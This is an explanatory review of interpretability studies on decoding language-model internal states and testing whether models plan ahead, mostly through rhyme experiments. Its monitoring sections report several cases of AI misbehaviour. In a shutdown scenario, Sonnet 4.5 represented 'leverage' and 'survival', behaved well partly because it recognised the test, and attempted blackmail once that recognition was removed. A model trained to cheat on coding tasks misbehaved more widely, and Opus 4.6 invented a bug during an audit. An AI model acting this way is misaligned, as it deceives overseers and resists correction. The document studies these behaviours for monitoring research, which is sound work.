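Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no generally accepted answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the opening of the model's response so that it endorsed the option the model had rejected. Immediately after this opening, "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the J-lens readout. It was much weaker when the opening matched the model's preference or stated a factual error.

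"BUT" may well have reflected a conflict inside the model, but it was a poor guide to whether the model was about to object. In 88 percent of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in 11 percent it ended the response. In the one remaining case, it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences.

### What a monitor can infer

Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's output and written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this may work less well as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads the model's internal states could catch some of what the text leaves out.

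In one safety test designed to elicit blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggested the model had recognized the situation as staged.

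When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses stating that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still refused in most cases, usually on ethical grounds. But its suspicion had evidently been one reason it had not attempted blackmail before, which the blackmail rate alone would not have revealed.

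A single alarming word is harder to interpret, because the readout is only a list of words and doesn't show who is doing what to whom. In one case, "fake" referred to a staged test. It also appeared, along with "fraud" and "injection", when Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated. There, the model was correctly identifying someone else's deception. In another audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one, and "fake" appeared as it did so, referring to the model's own deception.

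A word can also appear in the readouts before the model shows the behaviour that the word seems to reveal. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks, and that had then begun to misbehave more widely. On ordinary coding requests, the model's readouts at the start of a response contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a normally trained version's contained almost no such words. Anthropic takes this as evidence of the model's malicious goal.

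But much of the signal was already there after the model had trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. At that point, the words may have reflected the subject of the documents more than any intention. The signal grew during reinforcement learning and weakened after safety training, so it partly tracked the behaviour too. A monitor could reasonably send such a transcript to a person for review, but the words don't establish what the model intends.

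A readout that shows nothing concerning is even weaker evidence. The model that tracked line length without a number appearing in the readout could have been tracking something more important in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it no longer passes through content the J-lens can read. They recommend the lens for flagging cases because it takes little compute, only one matrix multiplication per layer, but they do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring.

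Other tools produce sentences instead of lists of words, which could make it clearer who is deceiving whom. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and a second copy to reconstruct the state from that description. During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

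The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent sentence could include details that the state doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey argues that worries about monitoring by text alone make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

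## How much about later words can be read from one position

Neighbouring words in ordinary text often predict one another. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model about to write "New" will almost certainly write "York" next. The state at "in" may therefore contain information about "York", whether or not the model has planned that word.

### Decoding the token after next

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much of this information they could recover from a single state of GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model. Two of their four methods are linear maps trained on 100,000 positions. The first maps the state directly to a score for every vocabulary token. The second works like a tuned lens aimed one position ahead. It predicts the final-layer state at that position, and the model's own unembedding matrix converts the predicted state into scores.

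The remaining methods transplant the state into unrelated text, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The researchers run the model on this prompt, replace the state at its last token with the state from "in" at the same layer, and see whether the model predicts "New" and then "York". A fixed prompt like this may fail to bring out information that the state contains, so they also train prompts, each made of ten vectors instead of words. Training adjusts the vectors so that the model's predictions match those in the original text as closely as possible.

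The table gives the accuracy for the token after next at layer 14, split by the length of the last token the model had read.

| Method | Under 4 characters | 4 or more characters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 26.5% | 23.9% |
| Linear map to the next position's final state | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Fixed prompt | 21.8% | 18.0% |
| Learned prompt | 46.9% | 52.1% |

A bigram baseline, which uses only counts of which token follows which, got 20.1 percent. The learned prompt did best at layer 14, halfway through the model, where its overall accuracy exceeded 48 percent. For the next token itself, accuracy peaked at the last layer. Information about later tokens thus seems easiest to extract before the model has turned its state into a prediction of the next token.

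The learned prompt did not rely on the transplanted state alone, however. In both transplant methods, the researchers also gave the model the token in between, so it only had to predict "York" after reading "New". GPT-J could often do that without the transplanted state, and probably better than bigram counts can. The linear maps received only the state, so their accuracy of about 25 percent is easier to interpret, though less impressive.

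The test was also easier than ordinary text because Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The learned prompt was 26 percent accurate when the model's confidence was below 30 percent, and 95 percent accurate when confidence was above 90 percent. Accuracy on names of several tokens, such as "New York City", was similar or slightly lower, at 44 percent, so these names do not explain the result.

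A model sometimes needs information about a later word to choose the current one. The choice between "a" and "an", for example, depends on the sound that comes next. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies the Future Lens method at the position where the model makes this choice. In late layers, the state at that position predicts the word after the article.

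### Stored for later, or useful already

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations of why a state helps with later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help at later positions. The noun after "an" could be a breadcrumb, since the model needs it to choose between "a" and "an".

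Pre-caching can arise because of how training works. The prediction at each position has a loss, which measures its error. Later positions use earlier states through attention, so the loss at "New", where the model has to predict "York", also affects what the model learns to compute at "in". The update to the weights is based on

sum over positions i and j ≥ i of the gradient of loss(j) with respect to the weights as used at position i

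The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, while those with j > i improve the states at position i for use in later predictions. Wu and colleagues remove the terms with j > i, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to everything before the current position, but it gets no training signal to prepare anything there for later predictions. The "myopia gap" is its loss minus that of an ordinary model.

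They first tried this on an artificial task designed to reward preparation. At each position n, the model receives a random number x(n) and a signal that tells it which of two answers to give. With probability p, the answer is

sin(10 x(n−1)) + sin(10 x(n−2)) + … + sin(10 x(n−10))

and otherwise it is just x(n). An efficient model computes the sine of 10 x(n) as soon as it receives x(n), though the current answer never requires it, and adds up the stored sines later. A model that has stored nothing must compute ten sines at once.

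Small two-layer transformers learned the efficient method under ordinary training. With p at 0.3, their loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. With p at 0.01, the loss was 0.096 for the ordinary models and 1.10 for the myopic ones. At that value of p, the chance that none of the next ten answers needs a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, so the ordinary models were computing sines that usually went unused. Linear probes recovered the sine of the current number from the state after the first layer, as the efficient method requires.

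Ordinary text gave a much smaller gap. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, from scratch:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Information from earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. So the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit without being trained to prepare for later tokens. In another test, a new model predicted each next token while reading earlier states from the ordinary model, so it didn't need to prepare information for later positions itself. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that preparing for later positions barely worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions.

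The gap grew with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes more important as models grow. But they started these runs from models that had already had ordinary training, because their dataset was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. Part of the gap may therefore have arisen because the new training had to undo what a larger model had learned. Today's leading models are far larger than any of these, so breadcrumbs may explain much less of their behaviour.

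Neither explanation settles whether a model plans a word. Storing the sines is preparation, but it isn't choosing what to write. If a model represents a noun in order to choose "an", that representation may later help cause the model to write the noun. This would meet the definition of forward planning, even though the representation began as a breadcrumb.

### Predicting a whole answer

Future Lens looks no more than four tokens ahead. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could predict properties of a model's entire answer, such as its length or the number of steps in a solution, from the model's state after it read the prompt. They trained small nonlinear probes on four open chat models and the four corresponding base models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

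For length and steps, the researchers report the Spearman correlation between the probe's ranking of the answers and the true ranking. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Each range below covers four models. In the "new prompts" rows, the researchers tested the probe on a different dataset from the one they trained it on.

| Property | Chat models | Base models |
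|---|---|---|
| Length, same dataset | 0.80–0.85 | 0.41–0.64 |
| Length, new prompts | 0.47–0.64 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Solution steps, same dataset | 0.67–0.82 | 0.63–0.84 |
| Solution steps, new prompts | 0.47–0.66 | 0.50–0.66 |

The other four properties were categories. Probes did better than chance at predicting which of four animals a story would introduce, which of five options the model would pick after explaining its reasoning, whether its answer to a hard question would be correct, and whether it would judge a factual claim correctly. Within each family, larger models generally gave better results for length and animals.

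A probe could predict many of these properties without finding a plan. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, so a probe could predict length from a state that encodes the type of request. A story that opens beside a pond is more likely to include a duck. Comparing the categorical probes with random guessing, as Dong and colleagues did, does not rule this out. A better baseline would predict the same properties from the text of the prompt alone. Length predictions were less accurate on new prompts, which suggests that the probes relied partly on features of the original dataset.

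The scores also include states from partway through the answer, not just from before it begins. To get more data, the researchers cut answers off several tokens before the end or before the key word and used the states at those points. It is presumably easier to tell that an answer is nearly over than to predict its full length from the prompt.

Dong and colleagues tried to prevent their probe from merely detecting the next token. If a model must answer yes or no in the language of the question, for example, a probe could distinguish "oui" from "yes" just by detecting that the next word will be French. They therefore told the models to give an explanation before choosing an option, so that the first word would not reveal the choice. This makes the problem less likely, but the model could still compute the answer while processing the question, and finding that answer with a probe doesn't show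 that the model later uses it.

Probe accuracy for the animal and for the answer's correctness was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models begin with an overall plan, then concentrate on local details. But the model may still have access to the information in the middle, because attention can retrieve it from earlier positions.

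The models were poor at estimating the same properties when asked. Base models' estimates of their answer length were close to useless, and chat models' were only slightly better. However, the researchers asked for each estimate in a separate run and compared it with an answer the model had given without being asked for an estimate. Asking for an estimate might change the length of the answer. Dong and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the models use the information that the probes find.

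### The horizon depends on the task

How far ahead the information extends may depend on what the model is writing. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, investigated this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × log₂(p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)))

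Here p(a, b) is the probability that A has the value a and B has the value b. Suppose A and B are both fair coin flips. If they are independent, each pair has a probability of 0.25 and every logarithm is zero, so the mutual information is zero. If they always match, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 90 percent of the time, it is about 0.53 bits.

Internal states have too many possible values to count in this way. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to summarize a group of states with one code from a limited set, chosen so that a second network could approximately reconstruct the states from it. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. One code summarized the states at all positions in the prompt and all layers but the last. The other summarized the final-layer state at a later position, which determines the token the model writes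 next.

Small models were trained from scratch on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar, where each token depends mostly on nearby tokens. Ten tokens ahead, the mutual information had dropped to about a fifth of its initial value.

In the second task, the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2 through a network of numbered nodes, whose connections the prompt listed in random order. The mutual information stayed high along the path. When two nodes lay between the start and the goal, the prompt code contained more information about the later one, although the model had to write the earlier one first. This would be consistent with the model working backwards from the goal, but the later node may also be easier to determine because it must connect directly to the goal.

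The method is a limited test of planning because the list of connections largely determines the valid paths, so any good summary of the prompt would contain information about later nodes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within the same experiment.

Their code also covers the whole prompt, while a readout covers one position. In a separate test on ordinary web text, the most recent 16 positions contained the most information about the next token, and most of that came from the last position. Earlier positions still contained some, so a readout at one position can miss information stored elsewhere.

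### Continuations the model does not use

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave each path-finding network two correct paths and one decoy path that shared no nodes with them. For instance, the model might write 1, 11, 8, 2 when 1, 17, 13, 2 was also correct. Using only problems that the model solved, they divided the prompt code's mutual information with the unused correct path by its mutual information with the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the model's states contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

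| Training | Short paths (accuracy) | Long paths (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 (92%) | 1.45 (60%) |
| Predict several tokens | 6.29 (88%) | 1.82 (85%) |

All the ratios were above 1, but they were much closer to 1 for long paths. The prompt contained the connections of all three paths, so merely copying the prompt would not explain the difference. The models evidently processed the valid alternative differently from the decoy, even though they wrote neither. The experiment doesn't show that they compared the two correct paths before choosing one.

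A later word in a readout may also belong to a continuation that the model never writes. When Pal and colleagues applied Future Lens to "Marty McFly from", some layers gave places such as "Australia" and "Boston" after "from", while later layers gave "Back to the Future". Both are reasonable continuations. The J-lens combines effects on many later positions, so its list could easily mix words from different continuations.

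Suppose a model has read "The flight left for" and gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Los" 0.4. If "York" always follows "New" and "Angeles" always follows "Los", an accurate lens for the token after next would show "York" at 0.6 and "Angeles" at 0.4, even though the model will write only one of them.

Picking a word from each position's list separately would produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" 48 percent of the time. For models trained to predict several tokens at once, *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) addresses this problem by adding a small network that takes the previously chosen token into account.

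The state at "for" is also the same whichever city the model later writes, because no position receives information from later ones. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, even a perfect readout at "for" could not reveal which city will appear. Both Pal and colleagues and Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the most probable token, which makes the continuation predictable from the start.

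With random sampling, researchers can continue the text many times from the same point and count how often each word appears. If "Angeles" appears in 40 percent of the continuations, a readout that contains it reflects a real possibility and is not wrong just because one run ends in "New York". A single run that ends in "Los Angeles" also does not show that the model was already certain to produce it.

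## Tests of whether a model plans its rhyme word

In a rhyming couplet, the first line limits how the second can end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Couplets are a good test of planning because few words rhyme with "grab it", but the model has much more freedom in the words before the rhyme. Researchers also know in advance where the rhyme will fall, usually several tokens after the line break, and can check it with a pronouncing dictionary.

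A correct rhyme alone isn't evidence of planning, because a model can produce the same line with or without a plan. The model could write "His hunger was like a starving" before choosing an ending, then use attention to look back at "grab it" and pick a word that fits both the sound and the sentence. Lindsey and colleagues call this improvisation. A model that plans would represent "rabbit" first and choose "like a starving" to lead up to it.

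### What counts as planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents some property of a later word at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. The paper calls planning successful if the representation helps cause the later word, and if the words in between make that word more likely.

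*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets similar conditions and shows how a model could meet the first without the second. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model did not choose "is" to prepare for "Austin". Predicting a later word with a probe is even weaker evidence of planning, since a probe could probably do this even for a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

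Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned these ideas into a stricter test that is largely automatic. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal vector into a small number of active features out of many thousands. Each feature has a direction, like a word in the J-lens. When the model is about to write one token, a feature counts as planning a later token if it meets two criteria:

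- **Future-token encoding:** the logit lens, applied to the feature's direction, ranks the later token near the top.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the direction at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the later token from the text.

If a feature points to the later token but affects it only at the position just before the model writes it, the test counts this as improvisation.

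Testing every feature separately would take too long, because a 100-token prompt in a model with 26 layers and 16,000 features per layer would need about 40 million tests. The researchers instead start with a set of 20,000 to 30,000 features that can recover at least 60 percent of the model's next-token prediction. They keep those that point to a later token, group the ones that point to the same token, and weaken each group together. If a group passes, they search backwards for the earliest position where it matters. They leave a case undecided if the later token is already in the prompt or if the intervention produces nonsense.

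Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both criteria at any point in the line. The features that contributed to "habit" included some for speech sounds and some for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Those that promoted "habit" itself affected the output only at the last step.

The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version had solved. The test found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which has index 1 in Python. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, one of its features already pointed to the "1" at the end of that rule. When the researchers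 weakened this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

The base version, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, its features pointed to both a "2" from the correct formula and an incorrect minus sign. Weakening the minus-sign features produced the correct formula, so a model can plan a token that leads it to a wrong answer.

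The test can miss a plan that involves features with no clear link to a vocabulary token, because its first criterion relies on the logit lens. It also left more than half of the programming tasks undecided, so the 13 cases are not a good estimate of how often the model plans.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues found much stronger signs of planning in Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a network with 30 million features that imitates the model's feedforward blocks, and traced which features contributed to "rabbit". Features for the rhyme sound were active at the word "it". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features then raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line, and the model did not use "habit".

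The "rabbit" features also contributed to an earlier word, "like", by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison, as expected if the model plans backward from its rhyme word.

Another experiment suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" from a different poem, intervening at one token position at a time. Only the intervention at the line break affected the final word.

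The researchers also injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" in one run and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" in another. One published line from the "rabbit" injections ends in "a timid hare", so that feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

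Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme. The 70 percent figure therefore measures how well the model can write towards a word that researchers insert, not how often it plans a word itself. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, which is more relevant to how often the model plans. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned.

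Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of ordinary planning than injecting "green", because the model had activated "rabbit" without intervention. But the detailed account of this planning comes from one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes.

### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

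The J-lens gives a similar result without a transcoder. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model had written any of it. When the researchers used the lens-coordinate swap to replace "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light".

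The change from "coming" to "morning" is stronger evidence of planning than the new rhyme. If the swap had only made "light" more likely at the end, the line might have become "Prepared to face the coming light". That would show that the swapped content can affect the last word, but not that the model prepares for it. Instead, changing the represented later word also changed the word before it to "morning", which makes "light" a natural ending.

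A simpler explanation, however, is that adding the direction for "light" might raise the score of "morning" directly, since the two words are related. Because the swap covered every position, including the one just before "coming", it also doesn't show that the content at the start of the line was responsible. The experiment on Haiku did show this, by varying the position. The result here also comes from a single example.

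Hanna and Ameisen tested for a direct effect of this kind on a simpler task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". In the Qwen3 family of open models, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and strengthening them made "an" more likely. Hanna and Ameisen then held all other features fixed, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. The effect became much weaker, so the "accountant" features had mostly acted through others, such as those for saying "a" or "an". The same control on the soldier couplet would help show why the model wrote "morning".

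The article task also shows that planning over a very short distance depends on model size. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a". Even so, Maar and colleagues could shift the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models they tested by steering the model towards a different answer at the question mark. The smallest of these models had 1 billion parameters. Their prompts included two worked examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which may have made the task easier.

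### A new rhyme, but not always a new route

A model has to prepare further ahead to complete a couplet. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines on 43 topics and had five Qwen3 models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, or 80 percent if words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", count as rhymes.

The features suggested that the larger models do most of the work of rhyming late in the second line. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed," the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". There was little sign of a planned ending when it began this line. Around halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought features for the "-ayed" sound into the second. The sound features stayed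 active until the model wrote "laid".

Hanna and Ameisen next tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the second line ended with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. They count this as forward planning, because a representation at the end of the first line influenced a word at the end of the second.

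Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, so the researchers tested whether those changes helped lead to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model complete both with the steering still on. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changed words did not seem to make it more likely.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with another test. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's states over 85 first lines that ended in that sound. The difference between two averages gives a steering vector from one rhyme to another:

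v = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the old rhyme)

They added this vector at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

Another test checks whether the earlier words in the second line make its rhyme more likely. It removes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model fill in the missing word. One unsteered line, "And stood for years, enduring every trick", was written to rhyme with "brick". Without the first line, the model has no sound to match, so if it still adds "trick" or another "-ick" word more often than chance, the earlier words in the second line must make that rhyme more likely. All 23 models scored above chance, and lines steered to a new rhyme scored close to unsteered lines.

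This result doesn't prove that the model planned a particular word. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about the night, and a second line on the same topic may well include "light" or "bright" even if rhyme plays no part. The steering vectors might also carry some information about topic, since lines that end in "-ight" often have related subjects.

The two tests also measure the effect of the words in between under different conditions. Maar and colleagues measure whether these words favour the rhyme when the model has no other information about it, while Hanna and Ameisen measure whether they help when strong steering already promotes the rhyme. If the words favour the new ending only slightly, the first test could detect this while the second shows no difference. The results are therefore compatible with weak backward planning.

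Maar and colleagues studied how the rhyme reaches the second line in Gemma2 9B, and their results also fit a late lookup. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, read from the last word of the first line and from the line break, and their outputs usually mattered only towards the end of the second line. In four examples, patching just these two heads reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the steering's effect on the choice between two continuations, such as "every trick" and "sun and rain" in the "brick" couplet. A lookup a few words before the end can therefore shape the final phrase without a plan for the whole line.

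Some Qwen3 features also suggested short plans. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a particular word before it wrote a phrase such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used features of this kind to steer the models as they continued children's stories. The larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". The results depended heavily on the steering strength, and few outputs were coherent while also containing the word and preparing for it.

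### Readable at the line break, used in one model

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information probes can read at the line break with the information the models use there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers began with a control on ordinary text. They trained linear probes on 1,000 passages to predict the token that the model would write a given number of positions later, then tested them on 200 more. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token no more often than the top five in a ranking by word frequency. This held at every layer of the three models they compared, the largest in each family.

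The researchers generated 1,200 couplets with Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They trained probes to predict the final word of the model's line, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word far better than probes in ordinary text predicted a word at the same distance. They also did much better than probes at the first few tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme word.

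To compare models, Ma and Rui subtracted the accuracy at the first token of the second line from the accuracy at the line break. The largest gap at any layer was 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model and 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only larger models had a gap clearly above zero.

The control shows that states don't generally contain this much information about a word eight tokens later, but not that the model has already chosen the word. Suppose the first line ends in "fright" and attention copies "fright" to the line break. A probe could learn that such couplets often end in "night" and predict the rhyme from the copied word alone. Ma and Rui themselves raise a version of this objection, that the line break may collect information about the rhyme that nothing later uses.

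The test used activation patching at one layer and position at a time. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in either "fright" or "fear". If copying a state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run made the completion rhyme with "fear", that state contained information about the rhyme. The test used five such pairs, with 20 completions sampled for each, or 100 per layer and position.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, at about the same depth that patching the line break began to work. The effect of patching the line break peaked at layer 33 of 62, where 63 percent of completions used the new rhyme (95 percent confidence interval: 48 to 78 percent). In every other model, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, even where the probes had found the rhyme at that position.

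Patching all layers at once gave the same contrast. The table shows the percentage of completions with the new rhyme for the two largest models in each family.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the eight smaller models, the line break never scored above 7 percent. Steering led to the same conclusion in the three largest models. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85 to 95 percent of the time across layers 30 to 40. It had no measurable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

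### Five attention heads

In Gemma-3-27B, some attention heads must move the rhyme information to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word of the first line. The top three gave that word 95 to 99 percent of their attention. Patching any single head, or the top three together, had no measurable effect. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 46 percent of completions.

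A stricter experiment isolated the route from the last word through these heads. The researchers first ran the "fright" prompt, replacing only the state at the last word with the one from the "fear" run, and recorded what the five heads wrote to the line break. They then ran the original "fright" prompt and inserted only those outputs. This gave the new rhyme in 57 percent of completions, about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33. Neither random sets of heads nor the feedforward blocks at the line break had any effect.

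The 90 percent is uncertain because it rests on only five pairs of prompts. It is also unclear how much the model relies on this route when nobody intervenes. In the same model, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only the last word of the first line or only the line break, and the model could still prepare for the rhyme and rhyme well. It failed only when they blocked both. The line break therefore carries usable information, but later positions can get it from the last word instead.

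These experiments also don't show that Gemma-3-27B has chosen a rhyme word by the line break. Patching a state from the "fear" prompt counted as a success if the line ended in any word that rhymed with "fear". In one case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The heads may have copied only the rhyme sound, and the model may have chosen "appear" later. In Haiku, by contrast, the features at the line break stood for particular words.

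### A failed search in small models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, originally reported that the Haiku result also held in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test on Gemma, injecting "around" raised its probability from almost zero to 46 percent at the last token before the rhyme and had no effect at any other position. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin acknowledged that this position differed from the one in the Haiku result and added that later experiments had found no effect at the line break.

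The position just before the output is a poor place to look for a plan, because an intervention there can act on the next word directly. In a follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected random features and found that most also had their greatest effect on their associated words at that position. The real rhyme features had a far larger effect than the random ones in Gemma and Llama, but the location of that effect is weak evidence of where the model chooses a rhyme.

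The follow-up then had the models write a whole line, as in the Haiku experiment. With a feature for "around" injected at the line break, Gemma 2 2B began its line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none at baseline. The injection had no effect on the word at the end of the line. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out.", which still rhymes with "about", the word the model had to match.

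Features might be the wrong tool for finding a plan in these models, so Jacopin also patched the full state at the line break in every layer. The replacement states came from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. Gemma's new line matched the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching. That difference could be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4 percent. The states at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme.

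Jacopin considers three explanations: planning at the line break may appear only in larger models, the plan may take a form that features don't capture, or these models may improvise. The patching result is evidence against the second, at least for a plan stored at the line break of Gemma 2 2B. It doesn't distinguish between the other two, which could both be true.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about where the model stores the rhyme information. A model may still plan even if patching the line break has no effect, because later positions can read the rhyme sound from the last word of the first line. Steering at that word changed the words leading up to the rhyme in models where steering at the line break did little. The line-break experiments by Ma and Rui and by Jacopin therefore don't contradict Maar and colleagues' evidence for backward planning.

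Model size explains only part of the remaining differences between results. Within Gemma-3, the line break mattered in the 27-billion-parameter model but not in the 12-billion-parameter one. But Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma2 9B at the line break, while Ma and Rui found no effect in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Something about the architecture or training must matter too, but nobody has identified what. The clearest evidence that a model plans a particular word for the end of a line comes from two Claude models, and it is hard for outside researchers to check because the models' weights are not public.

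The methods also detect different things. Transcoder features can pick out a single word, such as "rabbit", but may miss it if the transcoder has no suitable feature. Patching the whole state at a position captures everything stored there, but it can't distinguish a planned word from a copied sound. Average steering vectors represent a whole family of rhymes. So if one study finds control over the rhyme sound and another finds no planned word, both may be right about the same model.

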